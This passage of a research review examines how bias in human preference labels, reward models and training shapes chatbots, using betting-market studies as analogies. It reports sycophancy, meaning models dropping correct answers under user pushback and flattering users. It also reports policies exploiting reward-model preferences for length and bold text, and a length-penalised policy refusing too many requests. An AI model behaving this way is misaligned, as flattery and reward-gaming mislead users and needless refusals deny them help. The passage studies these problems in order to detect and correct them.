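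### When training leaves a bias alone or reduces it

Preference training does not always make models more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and a third checked its personal advice for excessive validation and evasiveness. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

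| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
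| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was close to zero. In the advice test, most of the increase over the base models came before preference training.

This is good evidence against blaming preference training for every sycophantic model, but it is weaker evidence about human raters, who did not label the pairs for Tulu 3 or OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the example answers used in fine-tuning came from larger models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have entered the process earlier. In all three families, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on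 the models' internal activity, but this had little effect on the finished models. All three also used DPO or a similar method on a fixed set of pairs. In the experiment with bold text, that approach enlarged the bias much less than repeated rounds did.

Optimisation can reduce sycophancy if the reward model favours corrections. Shapira and colleagues divided prompts containing a user's mistake into two groups, according to whether a reward model scored agreement or correction higher on average. As they increased n in best-of-n selection, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. Their mathematics also implies that training has little effect when the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, because it then produces few sycophantic answers to reinforce.

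Training with a reward model can also make outputs either longer or shorter. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded a policy for summaries consistent with the source, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

Some training methods add less length bias than others even when they start from the same scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model that its developers had trained to counteract length bias. Policies trained directly on its numerical scores showed much less length bias than policies trained with DPO and a related method, which first convert the scores into winners and losers. The conversion may bring the bias back because it discards the size of each difference, so a longer answer that scores 0.01 higher than the other answer is labeled the winner, just as it would be if it scored 2 points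 higher.

### Which step adds most?

For length and formatting, optimisation seems to add the most bias. In the experiment with bold text, the policy used bold in 4% to 27% of its answers depending on the training method, even though the reward model was the same each time. No study has found a comparable increase between the labels and the reward model. On edited pairs, the gap between people and reward models is large for length and vagueness, but those people were new raters, not the ones who supplied the models' labels.

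The reward model still determines the direction of optimisation, as the sycophancy results show. It can also add a bias that the labels lack, which is most likely why the assistant started writing lists. Biased labels are most dangerous when a feature is so rare that a hundred pairs can determine how the reward model treats it. Sycophancy in the three open models is an exception to this account, because most of it was present before any of these steps began.

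Nobody has followed a single bias from one set of human labels to a reward model and then to a policy while varying each step separately. Any ranking of the steps by their effect on the bias therefore relies on comparing different models, features and datasets.

Weaker optimisation also has a drawback as a remedy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that used the most bold text and lists also scored highest of the three on a widely used benchmark that adjusts for length. It won 33% of comparisons, while the policy after one round of DPO won 21%. But the benchmark's judge was GPT-4, and when the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo two answers that differed only in bold text, it favoured the bold one 89.5% of the time.

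## Can shared bias be detected without an answer key?

We cannot use a judge that favours bold text to test whether a policy uses too much of it. Economists who study betting can check against match results, and they have a simple method for testing whether a suspected cue distorts prices. Part of that method also applies to preference labels.

### Forecast errors in women's tennis

Economists call the method a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, after the two economists who proposed it in 1969. For each player in each match, the researcher calculates a forecast error

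e = y − z

where y is 1 if the player wins and 0 if she loses, and z is the probability implied by her odds. At odds of 2.00, z is 0.5, so the error is +0.5 if she wins and −0.5 if she loses. Over thousands of matches the errors should average out to a small negative number, which reflects the bookmaker's margin, and nothing that people knew before the match should predict them. To test a cue, the researcher fits

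e = a + b × cue + other terms

If b is positive, players with more of the cue win more often than their odds imply, so the market underrates them. If b is negative, the market overrates them.

In *Betting on a buzz*, Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2023) used this regression to test whether bookmakers misprice players who are attracting attention. They counted views of each player's Wikipedia page on the day before a match and divided them by her median daily views over the previous year. Their measure of attention is the natural logarithm of this ratio minus the logarithm of her opponent's ratio. If one player's page had 1,000 views instead of her usual 100, and her opponent's had 400 instead of 200, the measure is ln(10) − ln(2), or 1.61.

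The main sample had 15,854 player-matches from 2015 to 2018, two for each match. After controlling for the odds and the players' rankings, the coefficient on attention was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.004. In the example, the first player's chance of winning would be about 1.4 percentage points higher than her odds implied. Players who received unusual attention tended to lose, but bookmakers still underrated them.

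A simple fame bias would have produced the opposite sign. However, the measure compares each player's page views with her own past views, so a star whose page always gets thousands of views scores about zero on an ordinary day. The study therefore tests the effect of sudden attention, not lasting fame. The sign is also not enough to infer what bettors believed, because bookmakers may offer better odds on players whom fans want to back, as they seem to do for big Spanish football clubs.

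In a later thesis, Ramirez applied the same regression to players' looks and reported that bookmakers were biased towards the more "beautiful" player. This is closer to how raters may favour a well-formatted answer.

### One wrong price

Ramirez and colleagues also checked whether a bettor could have profited. They fitted the model to matches through 2018, used it to forecast matches in 2019 and early 2020, and simulated bets at the odds of one large bookmaker, Bet365. The 312 bets made a 17.3% profit on the money staked.

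In their correction, *Not feeling the buzz* (2025), Clegg and Cartlidge reproduced the original results exactly, including the coefficient, but found that most of the profit came from one bet. According to the 2023 preprint, the data listed a player named Hercog at odds of 5.50 when the best price in the market was 2.10.

One bad price could do this much damage because the simulated bettor staked more when the odds looked generous. Under the Kelly criterion, the bettor stakes p − (1 − p)/(odds − 1) of a fixed budget, where p is the forecast chance of winning. Suppose the model gave Hercog a 50% chance. At odds of 2.10, the bettor would stake 4.5% of the budget and make a profit of 5% of it if Hercog won. At 5.50, the bettor would stake 39% and make 175%, more than the 124% made on all 312 bets together.

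Correcting the price turned the 17.3% profit into a 7.4% loss. One strategy, betting on matches between closely matched players, still made 12.4%. The coefficient held after the correction because Ramirez and colleagues had estimated it from earlier seasons and from the average odds of 40 to 60 bookmakers, which a single wrong price barely affects. But when Clegg and Cartlidge continued the test after February 2020, the coefficient fell to 0.001, which chance could easily explain, and the strategy made no further profit. Bookmakers may have started to take attention into account, or the original effect may have been partly luck. A developer who finds a small bias in one batch of labels should likewise check for it in the next.

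### Why agreement is no reassurance

Without an answer key, developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree. This is a reasonable way to find careless raters, but a shared bias can raise agreement. The table uses the simple rater model again, in which Mantua is better than Florence by 0.5, and varies the weight raters give to fame.

| Weight on fame | Raters who choose Mantua | Chance that two raters agree |
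|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 70% |
| 3 | 8% | 86% |

A moderate bias reverses the majority but leaves agreement almost unchanged. A strong bias raises agreement far above the level among unbiased raters, so the developer would be most confident in the worst labels. If the developer then dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues, the people who chose Mantua would be the ones removed.

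Testing the reward model on labels it has not seen has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same group of raters supplied those labels, a reward model that has learned the raters' bias will predict the labels well.

### Questions with a checkable answer

The closest equivalent to the tennis regression uses the part of a dataset where someone can establish which answer is right. In an invented example, many raters compare a right and a wrong answer to each of 300 factual questions. Each answer contains a name, and the fame gap compares how many people read the two names' Wikipedia pages. The gap is 0 if the names are equally famous, 1 if one page has ten times as many readers as the other, and 2 if it has a hundred times as many. When the gap is 0, a coin toss decides which name counts as "more famous". The forecast is the share of raters who choose the answer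 with the more famous name.

| Fame gap | Pairs | Raters who chose the more famous answer | How often it was right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 62% | 56% | −6 points |
| 2 | 100 | 74% | 59% | −15 points |

The line that best fits these errors is

error = 0.5 − 7.5 × fame gap

The more famous answer is right more often, by about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in readers, so these raters have some reason to favour it. But their votes for it rise by 12 points for the same increase, and the coefficient of −7.5 is the difference (4.5 minus 12). The regression can therefore show both that a cue is useful and that raters rely on it too much, which the votes alone could not establish.

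The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to −1. Detecting a bias as small as the one in the tennis data would require many thousands of pairs. If each pair has only one label, the developer can use the reward model's predicted probability instead of the vote share.

Vote shares differ somewhat from odds. On easy questions, answers that get 80% of the votes might be right every time. The difference between 80% and 100% looks like an error but only means that a few raters made mistakes. The developer should therefore add the vote share to the regression, as Ramirez and colleagues did with the odds.

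The main weakness is that checkable questions may not be typical. Raters can look up a date, and may rely on fame less when they do, but they can't look up which of two towns a particular traveller would enjoy more. A bias that is small on factual questions could therefore be large on questions of preference. The regression also tests only the cues that somebody thought to measure.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

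Rewritten pairs like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for jargon and vagueness need no answer key, because the two versions are meant to have the same content. They show whether a feature influences raters, but not whether that influence is a bias. Editors can also change more than they intend. Fame is especially hard to isolate, because replacing Florence with Mantua in a travel recommendation changes the buildings, the crowds and the trains as well as the name. One workable test would compare two answers that both recommend Mantua, only one of which mentions that Virgil was born nearby. This would show whether a famous name attracts votes, but not whether raters prefer famous towns.

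### Rankings that adjust for style

Comparison sites have far too many votes to edit the answers, so they adjust for style statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ × d)))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, d is the difference in a style feature such as length, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The difference in length is divided by the total length, (length A − length B)/(length A + length B), so 40 tokens against 20 gives a much larger value than 520 against 500. The result is then rescaled so that one unit is a typical difference.

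Because each model has its own score, the estimate of γ depends on differences between answers by the same model. If a model tends to win when its answer is longer than usual and lose when it is shorter than usual, γ will be positive. Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are usually one unit longer. With LMSYS's estimate of 0.249 for length, its lead at equal length falls to 0.16, and it would win only 54% of the time.

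The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. The adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena*. For that study, ten AI systems each trained a chatbot from the same base model, then trained it further after seeing people's votes. The table compares the style weights from the study's two rounds of voting, both in October 2026, with those from 2024. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

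| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The new estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the weight on bold text disappeared between rounds. Long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so with so few votes, the weight for the same preference can shift from one feature to another. The total effect of style is easier to see. In the first round, adjusting for style cut the lead of NVIDIA's own chatbot over the best new one from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to 1 point (1,095 to 1,094).

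Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found the same overlap in a much larger sample of about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French site compar:IA. A typical difference in headings raised an answer's odds of winning by 22% when considered alone, but by 9% when they included the other formatting features.

They then added length and several measures of language to the analysis, using the 127,000 votes with complete data. Bold text still raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, and length raised them by 8%. A more varied vocabulary had the largest stable effect, at 17%, which would give an answer a 54% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. Few developers would have thought to test vocabulary, so lists of suspected biases are probably incomplete.

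With all these adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. If style were purely a bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it did. The benchmarks may measure different skills from those visitors care about, but the result is a reason to publish both rankings, as the researchers recommend, and not to treat the adjusted one as the truth.

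LMSYS acknowledged from the start that γ may include real benefits of length along with any bias. In the second round of RSI Arena, for example, the typical answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek's model grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot made the largest gain of the ten even after the adjustment for length. Its answers may have become more useful, or the adjustment may have been too small.

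The weights also depend on the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that style had different effects on answers that used web search, so in August 2025 the site made unadjusted scores the default again for its search ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula also fits some comparisons badly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. The scores are least accurate for developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one.

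Sites have gradually adjusted their rankings for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested emojis and tone in April 2025. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the adjusted weights for tone were all smaller than 0.05, compared with 0.238 for length, so much of that advantage probably came from other differences between the models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which does not measure the quality of the text.

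None of these rankings measures how famous the names in an answer are. A developer could add fame as another feature, measured by Wikipedia page views, using code Arena has released for adding features. The estimated effect of fame would still mix bias with merit, as the effect of length does, but it would show whether answers with famous names win more votes than the models' general quality can explain.

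### Comparing raters and conditions

A developer can also look for a bias by changing who judges the answers or how they judge them. If the votes change while the answers stay the same, the difference must come from the raters or their circumstances.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Votes in these chats favoured the model on the left, and models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added both features to its Bradley–Terry model to remove their effect. The preference for the left can be recognised as a bias without an answer key, because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. The preference for the same developer is harder to judge, because users may like what they are used to, or a model from that developer may continue the conversation more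 smoothly.

On compar:IA, bold text had a much weaker association with votes in conversations where the user had asked follow-up questions. Users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the difference may come from the people or their questions rather than from people caring less about bold text once they are more involved. Randomly assigning users to continue or stop would distinguish these explanations.

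Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of how distressing work affects raters. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they will prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. If so, labels should drift during a working session, even after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Stable labels would count against the hypothesis.

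They report no data, but in their example one label in five comes from a rater whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points. The most direct test requires records of what each rater saw and when, which developers and their vendors rarely release. A developer who had those records could compare the affected raters with the rest, and about 170 labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Without them, the developer could only compare all the labels from before and after the distressing work began. The shift would then be 3 points, and the same chance of detecting it would require about 4,400 labels from each period. Both figures assume independent labels, so real samples would have to be larger.

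Outsiders can study only the finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot in which three training stages of Tulu 3 8B would each answer 200 prompts five times. Software would measure features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings, and whether this happens mainly on prompts about grief or loneliness. The pilot can test whether these measurements are reliable. It cannot show that tired or distressed human raters caused the patterns it finds, because GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu's preference training.

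To test for a bias toward famous names, a developer could ask raters after each choice which of the names they had already heard of. Everyone would have read the same two answers, so if people who had heard only of Florence chose it much more often than people who had heard of both Florence and Mantua, this would suggest that recognition affects the labels. It would not prove that the first group was wrong, because people who have heard of Mantua may know more about Italy or prefer obscure places. The comparison would also miss any bias toward Florence's fame that both groups share.

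## Can labels be collected and combined so that the bias is smaller?

A developer who finds that raters share a bias can ask them a different question or combine their answers differently. An experiment on football betting suggests that the choice of question can greatly affect the size of the bias.

### Choosing a side or estimating the margin

In a study by Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, fans wagered more than $20,000 on NFL games over a season. The researchers had shifted the point spreads against the favourites, so the underdog was usually the better bet. According to a press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), 89% of the crowd's predictions were still for favourites. When the researchers warned bettors about the increased spreads, the figure was 83%.

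The bias grew during the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep trusting their intuition. A fan might, for example, credit a win to good judgement and blame a loss on a dropped ball.

The bias towards favourites disappeared when people estimated how many points one team would win by instead of choosing a side, and the resulting predictions were more accurate. If someone expects the favourite to win by five points and the spread is 6.5, that estimate counts as a bet on the underdog.

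The press release doesn't make clear whether the 89% is the share of individual bets placed on the favourite or the share of games in which most bettors chose the favourite. These can differ a lot. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with basketball, in which people chose the favourite 64.4% of the time, but a majority chose the favourite in 34 of 44 games (77%).

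In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons argues that bettors first answer an easier question, which team will win, and ignore the spread. They usually pick the favourite and rarely change their minds. Walker and colleagues found some support for this. In games where people named the likely winner faster, more of them also backed the favourite against the spread. Participants saw only statistics for unnamed teams, so the teams' fame cannot explain the result.

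Bettors do give the spread some weight. Shank found that they are less likely to back the favourite when the spread is very large. Similarly, a rater might choose Florence despite the traveller's mild dislike of crowds, but not if the traveller said that crowds cause panic attacks.

### Would ratings work better than choices?

A rater comparing Mantua with Florence may instead answer an easier question, such as which city is more impressive. Asking for a separate rating on each of the traveller's conditions would make them harder to skip. Suppose the rater gives Florence 10 out of 10 for architecture, 10 for its railway connections and 2 for lack of crowds, and gives Mantua 8 for each. Mantua wins 24 to 22, although the same rater might have picked Florence if asked to choose between them. The developer can turn the totals into an ordinary preference label, but has to decide how much each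 condition should count.

Numerical ratings can be erratic, as with the PRISM participant who scored the same reply 10, 50 and 100. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally with models of choice.

Estimates can be biased too. In *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, NFL fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for teams they favoured and 6.10 for teams they disliked, although the average across all teams had to be 8. In *Goal-line oracles*, people estimated the quality of the scoring chances each football club would create, and overestimated it for the "big-6" clubs. HelpSteer's raters gave numerical scores, which still favoured typical wording.

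Ratings should help most when raters answer an easier question instead of the one they were asked, and less when raters sincerely overestimate the famous option. Nobody seems to have tested whether ratings reduce fame bias in preference labels.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach keeps the choice between two options but adds a second question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people did not help, because those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

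Prelec and colleagues asked people to vote for an answer and to predict how others would vote. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

| Answer | Share of voters | Their average prediction of the "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 90% |
| No | 35% | 75% |

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%. Only 65% voted yes, so "no" received about 20 points more of the vote than predicted and is the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues got similar results when they asked people whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. 68% said yes, but the average prediction was 89%, according to Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*.

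To see why the method works, suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% if it were not, because some people would know the real capital. Imagine that everyone knows these two figures but is unsure which case is true. Someone who gives Philadelphia a probability p of being the capital should predict a "yes" vote of

60% + p × 30%

If p is 0.7, the predicted "yes" vote is 81%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, the "yes" vote would be 90%, which is higher than any uncertain person would predict, and "yes" would win. The majority votes "yes" in both cases, so only the predictions distinguish them.

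The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on several subjects, and 48% fewer on state capitals. Risk Frontiers points out that each state capital question named the state's most populous city, so these questions come close to a test of fame bias.

The method also helped with a bias among experts. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The method reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

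The method could do something similar for Mantua. In the simple rater model, fame is worth 0.9 points, so if the two towns were equally good, 71% of raters would choose Florence. In fact, 60% do. If raters know how strongly fame influences other people and predict, on average, that 71% will choose Florence, then Mantua does better than predicted and is the surprisingly popular answer. But if they predict an even split, Florence does better than predicted and wins. The method can correct a shared bias only if raters know that other people have it.

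### When the method fails

Some raters will have no idea how others will vote. If everyone guesses 50%, the method returns the majority's answer, as the economist Aurélien Baillon points out in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Something like this may have happened with Prelec and colleagues' general-knowledge questions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of them, and the method reduced errors by only 14%.

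The method's results have been less impressive for forecasts. Lee and colleagues tested it on NFL games, and Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on football, elections and basketball. The table shows the number of correct forecasts, counting ties as half. The first row comes from Lee and colleagues and the others from Rutchick and colleagues.

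| Forecasters | Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, self-declared experts | 256 | 172.5 | 174 |
| NFL, all students | 216 | 116.5 | 111 |
| NFL, students with the best quiz scores | 216 | 127.5 | 130 |
| US elections, all online workers | 110 | 87 | 88 |
| US elections, self-declared experts | 110 | 85 | 79 |
| US elections, workers with the best quiz scores | 110 | 87.5 | 91 |
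| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 465 | 306.5 | 313 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The method did slightly better than majority voting in both groups that Lee and colleagues selected with a quiz, but its results were mixed among self-declared experts. When the researchers included everyone, the method did much worse than it had with the self-declared experts. A developer who wants to use it should therefore test raters' knowledge first.

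Another problem with preference labels is that there may be no correct answer to recover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from different people does not reveal a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whom the developer samples and how the labels are combined. If 60% of travellers would enjoy Florence more, their votes for it are not mistakes, even if everyone had expected 71% to prefer it. The method is safer for a narrower question, such as which town better meets the conditions in the prompt.

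### Peer prediction

Surprisingly popular voting is related to peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. One version, the Bayesian truth serum, scores each answer based on the logarithm of its actual vote share divided by its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, a "no" would score about ln(0.35/0.15), or 0.8, and a "yes" would score about ln(0.65/0.85), or −0.3. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which discourages them from lying about how they expect others to vote.

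*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps another model, the "expert", predict other models' answers. The expert can be weak, but the method assumes it is honest. The paper reports that this approach resists deception.

These are models' answers, however, not human preference labels. Neither surprisingly popular voting nor peer prediction seems to have been tested as a remedy for fame or style bias in such labels. Peer prediction might even reward a shared bias. If most raters like headings, knowing that one rater chose the answer with headings helps to predict what the others chose.

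### Why weighting reliable raters can backfire

Developers often give more weight to raters who seem reliable. Dawid–Skene weighting estimates reliability from how often a rater matches provisional answers, such as the majority's choices, so it can give high weight to raters who merely share the same bias.

Suppose five raters judge many pairs in which an obscure answer is better than a famous one. Three of them choose the famous answer 80% of the time, and the other two choose it 20% of the time. The table shows the results when the method is simplified to treat each provisional answer as certain.

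| | Three raters who favour fame | Two raters who do not |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated accuracy, first round | 76% | 51% |
| Estimated accuracy, second round | 84% | 26% |

A simple majority is wrong on 65% of these pairs. After the first round, the two better raters have almost no weight, and the share of wrong answers rises to 90%. After the second, their weights are negative, so their votes for Mantua count as evidence for Florence.

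Real datasets also contain pairs in which fame is irrelevant or the famous answer is better, and these may improve the estimates. It is safer to measure reliability on pairs with checked answers, and to score pairs in which the famous answer is right separately from pairs in which it is wrong. A rater who scores 95% when the famous answer is right and 20% when it is wrong is probably relying on fame.

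*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways to monitor raters when no true label exists. One checks a rater's labels against an expert's, and the other checks whether the rater gives the same label twice. The second can catch people who choose at random, because they repeat their choice only half the time. But in the example above, both groups of raters would repeat their choice 68% of the time, so this test could not distinguish them. Comparing their labels with an expert's could, provided the expert does not also favour famous answers.

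### Training raters and rewording the question

A developer could instead try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple computer game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In the game, a delivery vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants saw two short paths and chose the one they preferred.

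We can sensibly judge a path either by the total points it earned or by how close its moves were to the best possible ones. A path that collects a few coins but leads away from the destination may win by the first standard and lose by the second.

The researchers taught one group to use the first standard and another to use the second, and left a third group untrained. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the standard they had learned. When the researchers taught new groups in the same way but had them judge a different game, only those who had learned to add up points still followed their training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the other standard was too tiring to apply.

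Changing only the question had a smaller effect. People who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" paid slightly more attention to points. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, one new question significantly moved people towards a standard the researchers had not intended it to promote.

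Labels that matched a standard more closely didn't always produce better reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to label by adding up points. The labels followed that rule closely, but reward models learned from them did worse than ones learned from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule, which can make it hard to work out the rewards from people's choices.

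The experiments show that training and wording can change labels, but they did not test whether raters can learn to ignore fame or style. The game also had a known scoring system, while nobody can tell raters exactly how much Florence's fame should count. A developer could ask which answer better meets the traveller's conditions instead of which one the rater prefers, then check whether the new wording changes the votes in the intended direction. Warning raters about the bias may not be enough, since the football bettors' choices barely changed after they were warned.

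### An "unsure" option

Raters who have no real preference may choose whichever answer is more salient. An "unsure" button gives them an alternative. Suppose 100 raters are choosing between Mantua and Florence. 40 have a considered view, and 24 of them prefer Mantua. The other 60 have no view, but if they must choose, 42 pick Florence because they have heard of it.

| What the 60 undecided raters do | Mantua's share of the votes |
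|---|---|
| All must choose | 42% |
| Half press "unsure", and the developer discards those labels | 47% |
| All press "unsure", and the developer discards those labels | 60% |
| All press "unsure", and the developer counts each as half a vote for each town | 54% |

The "unsure" option changes the winner only if most of the undecided raters use it. They may not, because a familiar name can make them feel confident. In Walker's experiment, people were more confident about games in which they named a winner quickly. The raters most attracted to Florence might therefore be among the least likely to press "unsure".

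If raters are often unsure about creative writing, for example, discarding these labels also means that the reward model will be trained on fewer comparisons of stories and poems. Counting each label as half a vote for each answer keeps those pairs in the data and trains the reward model to give the two answers more similar scores.

### Experts, separate correctness ratings and matched answers

Hiring experts does not fully solve the problem, because the art professionals shared a bias and length strongly influenced the lawyers described earlier. Giving labelers more time to check facts may help, but the evidence discussed earlier is weak.

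Asking for a separate correctness rating has clearer benefits. It may draw raters' attention to errors, as in Hosking's study, and it helps developers detect bias. Zhang and colleagues could estimate typicality bias in HelpSteer only because its raters had scored correctness separately from helpfulness. But correctness ratings can't fully protect against confidence bias, because a rater who believes a confidently stated falsehood will mark it as correct.

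Hiding models' names is easy, and comparison sites already do it, but the answers themselves can still contain famous names. A developer could remove some of these, for instance by replacing "Einstein recommended" with "a physicist recommended" when the source is irrelevant. This won't work for travel advice, because the answer has to name the places it recommends.

Matching answers for length keeps raters from choosing one just because it is longer. Judging by the lawyers' votes, this could make a large difference. But if every pair is matched, the labels contain no information about when extra length is useful, and the reward model may keep whatever preference for long answers it acquired in pretraining. A few unmatched pairs that slip into the data could also have a large influence, as the hundred pairs with lists did. It may be better to include pairs of unequal length, with the longer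 answer better in some and worse in others, and have careful raters check them.

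## Can the bias be removed from the reward model?

A developer who already has a biased reward model, or who uses one that somebody else trained, can try to correct its scores instead of the labels. Most research on such corrections concerns length, which is easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that early methods usually addressed one bias each, which researchers had to identify first.

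### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction charges an answer for each unit of the unwanted feature:

corrected score = score − λ × length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a 2024 version of the length penalty as a baseline, with λ = 0.001 per character. An answer 1,000 characters longer than its rival loses one point, which lowers its chance of winning an otherwise equal comparison from 50% to 27%. The penalty per character is the same for every prompt, so a thorough legal analysis loses as much as an equally long, padded answer to a simple question.

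Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with a fixed length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that they refused too many requests. Refusals are short, so the penalty may have encouraged them. But Miao and colleagues showed the excessive refusals only through examples and did not compare them with those of an unpenalised policy.

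### Projecting out a feature

A developer can also estimate how much the reward model pays for a feature, and subtract that amount:

corrected score = score − g × feature

Here g comes from a regression of the scores on several features at once. If each extra hundred words adds 0.3 points when the other features stay the same, the developer subtracts 0.3 points per hundred words.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, make a similar correction inside the reward model. Just before its last layer produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for wordy and concise correct answers to the same maths questions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the difference to a length of one gives a direction, p, that tracks wordiness. The correction is

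h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h extends in that direction. With two numbers instead of thousands, h = (3, 1) and p = (0.8, 0.6) give p · h = 3. The corrected list is (0.6, −0.8), which has no component along p.

Of the five reward models tested, an older one favoured long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and these models were more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one if the right one was wordy. The projection significantly reduced both biases.

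The correction also helped with hedging. Before it, all five models scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of doubt in front. Afterward, they scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

The projection worked much less well on sycophancy and on preferences for a particular language model's style. Fein and colleagues think these biases depend too much on context for a single direction to capture them.

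### Separate scores for quality and length

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the total:

score = quality score + length score

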